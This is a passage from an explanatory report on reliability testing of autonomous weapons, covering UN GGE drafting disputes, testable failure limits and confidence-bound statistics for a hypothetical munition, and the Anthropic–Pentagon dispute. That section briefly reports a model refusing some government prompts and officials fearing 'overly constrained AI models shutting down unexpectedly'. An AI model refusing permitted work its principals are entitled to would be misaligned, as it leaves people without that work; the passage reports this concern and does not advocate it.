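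The United Kingdom proposed the wording "including, when necessary, within simulations", arguing that a state may be able to establish the expected performance by other means. That is reasonable for a ship's gun, which a navy can test repeatedly against target drones. It is riskier for the munition, because the team cannot stage every mixture of traffic and weather on a range, and the amended text would let the team's own government decide when simulation was necessary. Spain preferred to shorten the wording to "conducting testing and evaluation", which does not specify where or how to test, but it did not oppose the chair's version.

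Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, warned that without the word "variable", the text on test conditions would allow tests in a few environments unlike those of actual use. It suggested either keeping the word or replacing it with "representative and anticipated". The ICRC had also proposed wording on representativeness, and Mexico accepted it. Singapore and Panama also supported the ICRC's proposal for this part of the paragraph.

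These adjectives would lead to different test plans. A team could satisfy "variable" by flying the munition over desert, snow and coast without testing it on a farm road. To satisfy "representative", it would have to find out where the force plans to use the weapon and test in similar conditions. "Anticipated" limits testing to conditions someone expects, which keeps the programme affordable but could leave out whatever an enemy improvises. A careful drafter would want both "representative" and "variable".

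The longest-running dispute was about the words "predictable" and "reliable". Mexico, Peru and Ukraine wanted predictability in the text. Peru and Ukraine also defended reliability, and Ukraine called the existing wording "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user or commander would want to know that a system is reliable and predictable. Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom accepted predictability but wanted to qualify it with "sufficiently" or "adequately". Several speakers credited this idea to France. Singapore said that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard the text required.

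If the provision required only understanding, the testing team would just have to describe the munition's performance accurately. A report that it strikes 30% of tractors in dust would be enough. If the provision also required reliability, the munition would have to meet a minimum standard, and the same report could end the programme or restrict the munition to clear weather.

The qualifier "sufficiently" makes the requirement usable. No weapon is perfectly predictable, so an unqualified demand would either rule out every autonomous weapon or, more probably, have no practical effect. Australia also stated the purpose of this predictability, which is to inform human judgement and ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with IHL. The team can therefore work towards the estimates that a commander needs for a proportionality assessment. Without a stated purpose, the requirement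 would be much weaker, because each state could choose its own. None of these proposals included a figure.

Requiring systems to be "explainable" and "traceable" would add to the team's paperwork and possibly to the weapon's hardware. The United Kingdom wanted the text to require that performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who decide how the system is developed and used. It took "traceable" to mean that engineers can reconstruct the system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, and it thought "explainable" already covered most of this. Utrecht University preferred to move traceability to the paragraph on investigating incidents and recommend there that states keep records such as operational logs. If a munition destroys itself when it strikes, its log is useful only if it is transmitted beforehand, and the team would have to specify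 this before settling the design.

Because some delegations objected that the four terms do not come from IHL and others were unsure what they meant, Utrecht University also suggested writing the substance of the terms into the relevant paragraphs instead of listing them in one place. It argued that the ban on effects that cannot be anticipated already covered predictability, and that the paragraphs on testing and biased data covered much of reliability. This approach could preserve the substance even if the terms were dropped, but testing teams would again have no explicit threshold for reliability.

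### The text that states adopted

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that he had kept the disputed terms because many delegations attached great importance to them, and that he had added an explanation of what each meant and required in this context. He had also made what he called a small amendment, under which states would ensure that something "can be understood" rather than that people understand it, because the latter is difficult to ensure.

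That amendment shifts responsibility. Under the December wording, a state fell short of the stated aim if its commanders misunderstood the munition, however good the test report was. Under the new wording, the state only has to make the information available and intelligible. Its testing team would still have to write a report that commanders could understand, but nobody would have to check that they had understood it. This moves the text further from what Article 36 had asked for.

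States adopted the final report by consensus late on 4 September. A few days later, the chair summarised it for the committee preparing the convention's review conference. In the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes a broad range of measures to reduce risk across a weapon's life cycle. These measures are based on a requirement that people be able to understand how the weapons are used and what effects to expect as circumstances vary.

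| Version | Testing | Predictability and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Testing and evaluation, including "realistic simulations" | Neither word. A ban on use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited |
| 7 July 2026 | Testing in realistic and variable operational environments | Targeting functions "adequately" predictable and reliable, with traceability and explainability |
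| Text debated on 2 September 2026 | Simulations, without "realistic" or "variable" | Both words, without "adequately" |
| 3 September 2026 | Use and effects "can be understood" | Disputed terms kept, with explanations |
| Adopted on 4 September 2026, as the chair summarised it | Use and anticipated effects can be understood | Not mentioned in the summary |

The adopted report therefore keeps the idea of understanding from the December draft, in its weaker form. The chair did not mention predictability or reliability, but he was summarising the whole report in a few sentences, so the words may still be in it. The draft of 3 September cannot be relied on for the final wording, because states negotiated into the last evening. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. A testing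 team that wants to cite the provision should take it from the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, not from a draft.

Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report failed to reflect all the progress made in the group but gave states enough to begin negotiating.

### "Should" and "must"

The December draft prohibited using a weapon without being able to anticipate and limit its effects, but it said only that states "should" test their weapons. In texts of this kind, "should" introduces a recommendation. Treaties usually state obligations with "shall", and the GGE used "must" in several places where states considered themselves already bound. Under the draft, a state that skipped the tests would have broken a rule only if it then used the weapon without being able to anticipate and limit the effects.

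In practice, a state can seldom anticipate what a recognition program will do on a farm road without testing it. The ban therefore gives states a strong reason to test, but lets them decide how and how much. The adjectives in the testing provision were meant to settle part of that, which may be why delegations fought over them.

The chair deleted one paragraph because of a dispute over its verb. In the December draft, it committed states to the position that they "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. The chair explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked diluting obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The United States took a related position on the whole text, which it wanted to state legal principles accurately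 and make clear which parts were not law.

Even "must" has limited force in the adopted report. Hours before adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the "must" paragraphs reflect existing obligations and bind each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It added that accepting them did not mean recognising them as customary law. Turkey gave six examples, including paragraph 37, on legal reviews, and paragraph 32, which in the July draft was the ban on effects that cannot be anticipated. It did not name paragraph 38, which was probably the one on testing, since testing came directly after legal reviews in the previous day's draft. This suggests that testing remained a recommendation, though Turkey indicated that its list was incomplete.

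### The November mandate

The GGE recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the group's elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

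Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, wanted each state to decide on its own forms of human control, and hoped the GGE would continue as a forum for discussion. The United States had been fairly positive about the GGE's text, calling it a sufficiently robust basis for further discussion, but Edwards reported on the opening day that it was expected to oppose negotiations on a treaty.

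*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining over the mandate. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, states dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

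Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but his account of Russia's objections fits what Russia had said publicly. He says the United States shares responsibility for weakening the text over the week, but he doesn't attribute any of the final night's deletions to it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from both countries.

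The new mandate goes a little further than the old one. The GGE's earlier task was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (CCW High Contracting Parties, 2025). States have now agreed to produce the instrument itself. They have not agreed on whether it will be binding, and because decisions require consensus, any state can block a binding instrument.

The effect of the testing provision depends largely on the form states choose. In a binding protocol, "shall" would require the states that join to carry out representative testing, and one government could ask another to show how it had complied, whereas in a political declaration the same sentence would only be advice. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" also matters, because the ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects is the part of the GGE's work that most clearly makes testing necessary.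 The mandate does not exclude such a ban, but its supporters will have to win agreement on it again. Meanwhile, the team testing the munition must use the pass mark set by its own government.

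## Setting the conditions of use and the level of performance required

A government that sets its own pass mark has to write a claim that trials can test. For the munition on the farm road, the claim must state where and against what the force may use it, and how often it may fail there. Officials should write the claim before the trials begin, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the conditions in which the weapon happened to do well.

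### Conditions of use

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (*Ethik und Militär*, 2024) uses the example of a rifle to explain why a claim of reliability should state the conditions of use. A rifle may jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a dependable rifle unreliable within an hour. The article therefore proposes asking whether a weapon is reliable for a particular user performing a particular task.

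An autonomous weapon needs a longer list of conditions than a rifle does because it also selects what to strike. The list for the munition might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Condition | Entry for the munition | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Two named models of tracked troop carrier | Wheeled carriers look more like lorries |
| Terrain | Unpaved roads through open farmland | Thick foliage can mask a vehicle's heat |
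| Civilian presence | Up to 40 civilian vehicles during the search, including tractors with trailers | Each one is another chance of a wrong strike |
| Weather and light | Daylight, no snow, visibility of at least 2 km | Glare from snow and dust in the air hinder cameras |
| Enemy countermeasures | Smoke, camouflage nets and radio jamming, but not decoys | The trials will include only the first three |
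| Duration | Two hours | Information about traffic goes out of date |
| Area | 5 km of road | Somebody must know what else uses it |
| Number of strikes | One per munition, four munitions at most | Total expected harm grows with each launch |

Which civilian objects belong on the list depends on the weapon's sensors, since a tractor may sound like a troop carrier even if it looks nothing like one. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that some anti-tank weapons search for vehicles by sound or ground vibration, and that construction or farm machinery can set them off.

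The claim should also state how the force will keep the weapon within each condition. A timer and a programmed boundary can enforce the limits on duration and area. No device on the munition can count the tractors on the road before launch, so that limit depends on people checking. *Reliability Standards* points out that an autonomous weapon also needs people to maintain its hardware, fix its software and arm it, and that their skill affects how well it works. If the manufacturer's engineers prepare every munition for the trials but conscripts prepare them in war, the trial results will probably overstate how well the weapon works in war.

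### Four kinds of failure

The munition can fail by flying past a troop carrier without reacting, diving at a tractor, selecting a carrier correctly but landing 30 metres away on a farmhouse, or continuing its attack after the operator has ordered it to break off. Failing to react to a carrier mainly hurts the force that launched the munition, though it may also lead that force to attack again. Selecting the wrong object and diving inaccurately are the failures that kill civilians directly, and if the munition does not break off when ordered, the operator loses the last chance to prevent either.

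An overall accuracy figure can hide the failure that matters most to civilians. Suppose two versions of the recognition software each classify 1,000 vehicles in a trial, 950 of them carriers and 50 tractors.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers recognised, out of 950 | 940 | 925 |
| Tractors correctly ignored, out of 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| False-positive rate (share of tractors treated as targets) | 40% | 10% |
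| Expected matches among 40 tractors on the farm road | 16 | 4 |

Both versions are "97% accurate", but version A is four times as likely to mistake a tractor for a target. The accuracy figure obscures this because the trial contained 19 carriers for every tractor, whereas the farm road has more tractors than carriers. An official who looked only at missed targets would prefer version A. The software scores how closely an object matches the target profile, and engineers can often turn one version into the other by changing the threshold for a match. With a lower threshold, the software detects more carriers but also mistakes more tractors for carriers. A requirement that sets only the detection rate therefore encourages the developer to lower the threshold.

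Even a low false-positive rate can add up to a high risk over a whole search. If the rate is 1%, and 40 tractors but no carriers use the road during the search, the chance that the munition strikes a tractor is about one in three, assuming that the errors are independent. The chance would be lower if carriers were also on the road, because the munition might strike one first and end its search.

The claim must also define success as hitting a lawful target, because a weapon can work exactly as designed and still hit something protected. *Reliability Standards* describes anti-radiation missiles, which generally home in on the strongest radio source in view and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. It calls a strike on a civilian source predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile in the wrong place. That description of the missile is fair, but a tester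 who counted any hit on the strongest source as a success would count the destruction of an airport radar as one.

### From a vague requirement to a testable one

A first draft of the requirement for the munition might be:

> The munition shall reliably distinguish military vehicles from civilian vehicles.

No trial could fail this, because "reliably" has no number and the sentence has no conditions. A second draft might replace the adverb with a figure:

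> The munition shall classify vehicles with at least 97% accuracy.

Testers could check that, but both versions of the software above would pass. A usable draft gives each kind of failure its own limit:

> Within its conditions of use, and with ordinary crews preparing and launching it, the munition shall:
>
> 1. strike a troop carrier on at least 80% of flights in which one passes through the search area;
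> 2. treat no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles of any listed type as a target;
> 3. land within 2 metres of its aim point in at least 95% of strikes;
> 4. break off in at least 99% of cases when the operator orders it to 5 seconds or more before impact, and disarm itself if it loses the radio link.
>
> The trials shall support each figure with 95% confidence.

The words "of any listed type" prevent good results with cars from hiding poor results with tractors. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is worked out from the share of flights on which a wrong strike would be accepted. With 40 civilian vehicles on the road and no carriers, it allows a wrong strike on about 4% of flights. Officials who would accept only 1% would need a limit of about 1 in 4,000, and a stricter limit takes more trials to support.

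The limits also conflict. A munition that disarms itself whenever it loses contact is safer for farmers, but an enemy can defeat it by jamming, and the first figure may then be impossible to meet. If jamming stays among the conditions of use, officials have to decide which limit to relax before the developer makes that choice for them.

### The trained soldier as a benchmark

Testers can check whether a weapon meets these limits, but test results cannot justify setting the figure at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100. One intuitive standard is that an autonomous weapon should do no worse than a trained soldier. Wood applies a version of this standard to weapons that recognise enemy uniforms, which he thinks should perform about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation.

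That standard depends mostly on what "in a similar situation" means. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench with the crew of an aircraft strafing it. The infantry can hear screams and look at a person before firing, so they are legally expected to notice who is too badly wounded to fight. The aircrew can see much less, and they are judged on the information reasonably available to them. He argues that critics who expect an autonomous weapon to recognise every wounded soldier hold it to a stricter standard than the aircrew.

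The rule about available information protects people who had to decide with what they knew. A force that sends a weapon with poor sensors has chosen to have less information, so the comparison with the aircraft is only partly fair. The ICRC's point that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take a precaution applies here too. Wood partly accepts this, since he thinks a weapon's limitations should restrict where forces may use it.

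The larger problem is that nobody knows how often soldiers misidentify targets. Wood gives no error rate for them, and the existing data measure something else. Friendly fire, for example, caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. This shows that trained people misidentify targets with terrible results, but a share of deaths is not an error rate. Calculating one would require the number of times soldiers had a friendly vehicle in their sights, including the times they correctly held fire, and armies do not normally record those. Counts of civilian deaths have the same gap and are often disputed. They also tend to combine people whom soldiers mistook for fighters with people who died beside a lawful target.

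Simulators can produce a proper error rate for people, but the people in them are not tired or afraid of dying. The most useful comparison would be to show trained soldiers the same sensor images that the munition receives and count the errors made by each. The result would hold only for that task. *Reliability Standards* objects even to this direct comparison and proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. That comparison is closer to what matters in war, but it is much harder to measure.

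Even if the munition and human gunners had the same error rate, their risks would differ. One gunner who mistakes a tractor for a carrier does not cause the next gunner to make the same mistake. But every copy of the munition's software has the same flaw, so they could all misidentify a trailer of an unfamiliar shape on the same day.

### The alternative weapon as a benchmark

ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* interviews Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It notes that people judge a self-driving taxi against a human driver, but the relevant comparison for an autonomous weapon may be an artillery shell.

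Wood develops the idea with an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work in the building, and he stipulates that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and slightly endanger the offices next door. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five cleaners and secretaries. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm makes the bomb the unlawful choice. On his reading, the principle of distinction regulates attacks and the people who make them, so critics who say that the drone "fails distinction" are holding a weapon to a legal requirement that applies only to its user and that no bomb could meet.

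The example is persuasive against the view that any known rate of mistaken strikes makes a weapon unlawful, but it depends on three assumptions that a real attacker may not be able to make. The first is that the attacker knows the drone's error rate in that building. If the drone might shoot every civilian there, it would spare hardly anyone whom the bomb would kill. The second is that the operation is a single attack on the command centre. Under the ICRC's definition, each selection and engagement is a separate attack, so the drone's shot at a cleaner is harder to describe as incidental. The third is that the bomb is the only alternative. If the attacker could wait until the cleaners go home, or have an operator look through the drone's camera before each shot, the autonomous mode may no longer be the least harmful choice. A force that has bought only bombs and autonomous drones would easily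 meet a standard that requires only the least harmful available option.

*Reliability Standards*, which rejects general verdicts on autonomous weapons, is open to a similar objection. In its example, an anti-radiation missile is acceptable only if the user knows which civilian transmitters are in range. Where users seldom know this, case-by-case judgements will reject the missile nearly as often as the critics' general verdict does.

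### A ceiling on wrong strikes, or no civilians at all

An absolute ceiling, such as the limit of 1 in 1,000 above, does not require the missing data on soldiers or depend on what else is in the arsenal. Testers can check whether a weapon meets it before anyone has planned an attack. But any particular number is partly arbitrary, and none of the states that asked the GGE for "sufficient" reliability proposed one. A strict ceiling could also keep Wood's drone in storage while the bomb remains in use, and a lenient one could encourage commanders to treat approval of the weapon as permission to attack. Meeting the ceiling does not make an attack lawful, because proportionality depends on the value of the particular target.

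The ICRC would avoid choosing a rate by keeping autonomous weapons out of places where civilians or civilian objects could trigger a strike. Unlike a ceiling or a comparison, this also protects civilians from errors that the trials did not reveal. The rule is practical for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, but it would amount to a ban on the farm road and in most inhabited places. It also requires someone to know that civilians will stay away for as long as the weapon searches. Wood would object that in the command centre the rule protects the cleaners from the drone, but the bomb could still kill them.

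These standards suit different decisions. The comparison with other weapons belongs with the commander who plans the attack, because it depends on the target and on what is available that day. The official who approves the munition needs a standard that testers can check in advance, so a ceiling for each type of civilian object covered in the trials is a better fit. For objects the trials have not covered, there is no rate to compare with a ceiling, so the ICRC's restriction is the sensible default. The soldier's performance is mainly useful for checking whether the ceiling is absurdly strict or lax, though better data could give it a larger role.

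A government may also want stricter limits for riskier uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the US military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, came into open conflict over who decides that a system is reliable enough. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern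 District of California, the Department asked in autumn 2025 for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on improving their reliability and that the Department had not accepted. In earlier emails, which the court's order summarises, he attributed the company's view to its training and testing of Claude and its knowledge of how the models fail. WBUR (2026) broadcast his remark that today's models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has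 solved.

In the documents and statements described here, the Department did not claim that Claude was reliable enough to select and strike targets. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services and to use models free of policies that might limit lawful military applications. On 24 February, according to an account that the Department did not dispute in court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. Three days later he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Michael's memorandum supporting the action against Anthropic even described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation".

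The Department also denied wanting such weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes a filing that rejects using AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but that a person can exercise it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Such a weapon involves a human, so the denial does not cover it, even though it is fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense.

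Anthropic feared that a model would strike the wrong people, while the Department feared that a restricted model would fail to act when troops needed it. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, as Claude's commercial version did with some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

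Neither Amodei's statement nor the January memorandum gives a failure rate, a task or a set of test conditions, so outsiders cannot check whether Claude would have met a requirement like the one for the munition. There may have been no specific weapon to test. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon as of April 2026. Without a stated use, "not reliable enough" is a judgement about a technology in general, and *Reliability Standards* would object to it for that reason. But whoever proposes a particular use should bear the burden of proof, and the Department offered no evidence for one.

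The memorandum makes it less certain that such evidence would come first. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. These orders cover military AI in general and do not set a performance level for weapons. The memorandum does not mention the requirement for human judgement, which the Congressional Research Service in April still described as in force, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) suggests that the memorandum removed it.

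In March the Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The district court struck down one designation on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would. The rulings concern the government's powers and the company's rights, and neither settles how reliable a model must be before it can control a weapon. Congress had not legislated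 on that either as of the Congressional Research Service's April report, which left the Department to set the standard itself.

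## Measuring reliability in tests

The requirement for the munition on the farm road sets four limits, each to be shown with 95% confidence. Testers cannot observe a failure rate directly, so they count trials and failures and work out which failure rates those counts make implausible. Ten flights without a failure rule out very little, because a munition that fails on one flight in ten would still complete ten in a row about a third of the time.

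### From clean trials to a failure rate

Suppose the munition fails with probability p on every trial, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. Its chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

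This value is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the chosen level of confidence. With more than about 30 trials it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3%. Supporting a claim of at most 1% takes 299 clean trials, and a claim of at most 0.1% takes 2,995.

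The 95% refers to how reliable the method is across many test programmes, not to the particular munition tested. A team that always calculates its bounds this way will state a bound below the true rate in no more than 5% of its test programmes. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials have not shown that it is.

If the munition fails once, the testers add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

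(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

After one failure, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. A second failure raises the number to 628. An observed rate can also mislead. If the software misidentifies 3 of 300 tractors, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound calculated by the same method is about 2.6%. An official who compares only the observed rate with a limit of 1% could approve a weapon whose true error rate is more than twice the limit.

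The four limits for the munition need very different numbers of trials.

| Limit | Failure rate allowed | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a carrier on at least 80% of flights in which one passes | 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Land within 2 metres in at least 95% of strikes | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Break off in at least 99% of cases when ordered | 1% | 299 | 473 |
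| Treat no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles of each type as a target | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The last row applies to each type of vehicle separately, so a list of five types requires nearly 15,000 encounters. The stricter limit of 1 in 4,000 would require almost 12,000 encounters for each type.

A weapon that meets the requirement can still fail such a test by chance. If the munition's true rate of failing to break off when ordered is 0.5%, half of what the requirement allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A team that expects occasional failures should plan a longer test programme that allows for some.

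Programmes for expensive weapons may have data from only a handful of shots. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57s, which are non-autonomous 30,000-pound bombs, on underground nuclear sites in Iran. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions, reported that the bombs "functioned as intended". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, this success led the office to stop overseeing the weapon. On their own, 14 successes in 14 drops are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, though earlier tests may have provided further evidence.

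### How the numbers grow when failures are rare

In the best-known calculation of this kind, Kalra and Paddock worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety (*Driving to Safety*, RAND Corporation, 2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

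That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet whose true death rate was 20% below that of human drivers. It would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate with 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the same hundred cars could cover in two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

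Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the shorter distance. It had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could produce a count of 3 even if the expected number were as high as about 8, but that is still far below 58. Detecting a difference this large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement.

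Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they cannot be used to answer RAND's question about deaths alone. Waymo also collected them while carrying passengers, after deciding by other means that its cars were safe enough to release. An army cannot send armed munitions over farmland for years to find out how often they hit tractors. It can fly unarmed munitions instead, but it would need thousands of tractors to test them on.

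### What breaks the calculation

The formulas assume that the trials are independent. Suppose testers show the software 300 pictures, ten of each of 30 tractors, and it classifies all of them correctly. If its answer depended only on which tractor it saw, the ten pictures of each tractor would count as one trial, and the upper bound on its error rate would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

The correct figure usually lies between those two. A common correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pictures of each tractor and ρ is the correlation between the results for two pictures of the same tractor. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 pictures are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the bound is about 5%. A team that has seen no failures cannot estimate ρ from its own results. It would do better to photograph more tractors than to take more pictures of the same ones.

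Flying more copies of the munition does not solve this problem. Flying 300 copies tests 300 cameras and motors, but every copy runs the same software. Copies that share software can fail for the same reason, as two Waymo cars did in Phoenix in December 2023 when they hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, according to ABC15's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck*. The Drive's *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* (2024) adds that the crashes happened in different places and that Waymo recalled the software across its entire fleet.

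Shared errors also make it harder to predict from a failure rate how many munitions will fail in use. Suppose a force launches 100 munitions, each of which meets one tractor, and tests found a false-positive rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, about one munition will strike wrongly, and there is almost no chance that ten will. But the 1% may all come from one design of trailer, pulled by one in a hundred of the tractors tested, that the software always misclassifies. In a district where every farmer owns a trailer of that design, all 100 munitions could strike wrongly. A test report should therefore count the failures and describe the objects that caused them.

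Developers can also spoil a test by learning from it. If the software misidentifies 3 tractors out of 300, engineers can retrain it until it classifies all 300 correctly. The second result does not support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, because the engineers selected the new version for its performance on those same tractors. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test data that share no examples with the data used for training or earlier tests. Testers must also withhold the test data from developers. This protection weakens each time developers learn which withheld examples the software got wrong, so a team that tests repeatedly needs new examples.

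A less obvious mistake is to decide when to stop testing based on the results. A team might plan 299 trials, see one failure, look up the number of trials required when one failure is allowed, and continue to 473. After a second failure, it might continue to 628. Each step looks legitimate because each figure is correct for a team that chose it in advance. But a munition whose true failure rate is exactly 1% now has three chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 9%. It would rise further if the team kept extending the test. Some statistical designs allow several looks at the data, but the team must fix the stopping rules before the first trial and plan for more trials overall.

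The last way to improve a result is to argue about what counted as a failure. After 3 failures in 300 trials, a review board might decide that a crew loaded the wrong settings in one case and that dust exceeded the permitted level in the other two. If it removes all three trials, the remaining 297 contain no failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 2.6% to about 1%. Without the exclusions, the team would have needed 773 trials with only 3 failures to support the same claim. Some exclusions are justified. The dust may have been outside the conditions of use, but crews who load the wrong settings in trials will also do so in war. Testers can guard against unjustified exclusions by defining failures beforehand, giving the scoring to people who do not answer to the developer, applying the same scrutiny to successes, and publishing the result with and without the exclusions.

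Even accurate test results can stop applying if the weapon changes. Boeing flew hundreds of test hours in prototypes of the T-7A, a training aircraft. The Pentagon's chief tester said evaluators could not use those hours to judge the aircraft's effectiveness because the design had changed so much, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in February 2025. An update to a weapon's recognition software can make earlier results unusable overnight.

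### Combining figures for components

Trials of complete munitions are expensive, so engineers often test the parts separately and combine the results. Suppose the camera captures a usable image of a passing carrier on 98% of flights, the classifier recognises 95% of carriers, the communications work on 99% of flights and the fuse detonates 97% of the time. If the mission needs all four, the usual estimate is their product:

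0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

The munition should then succeed on about 89% of flights. This estimate holds only if the components fail independently and each figure describes the component as it works inside the weapon. Engineers may have measured the classifier's 95% on sharp photographs, whereas the munition's camera takes blurred ones from a vibrating airframe. They may also have compressed the software to fit the munition's small processor, which can change its answers. DoD Manual 5000.101 tells testers to check the effects of such compression and to evaluate the AI model together with the rest of the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that subsystems can appear to work well separately but prove ineffective or inconsistent together.

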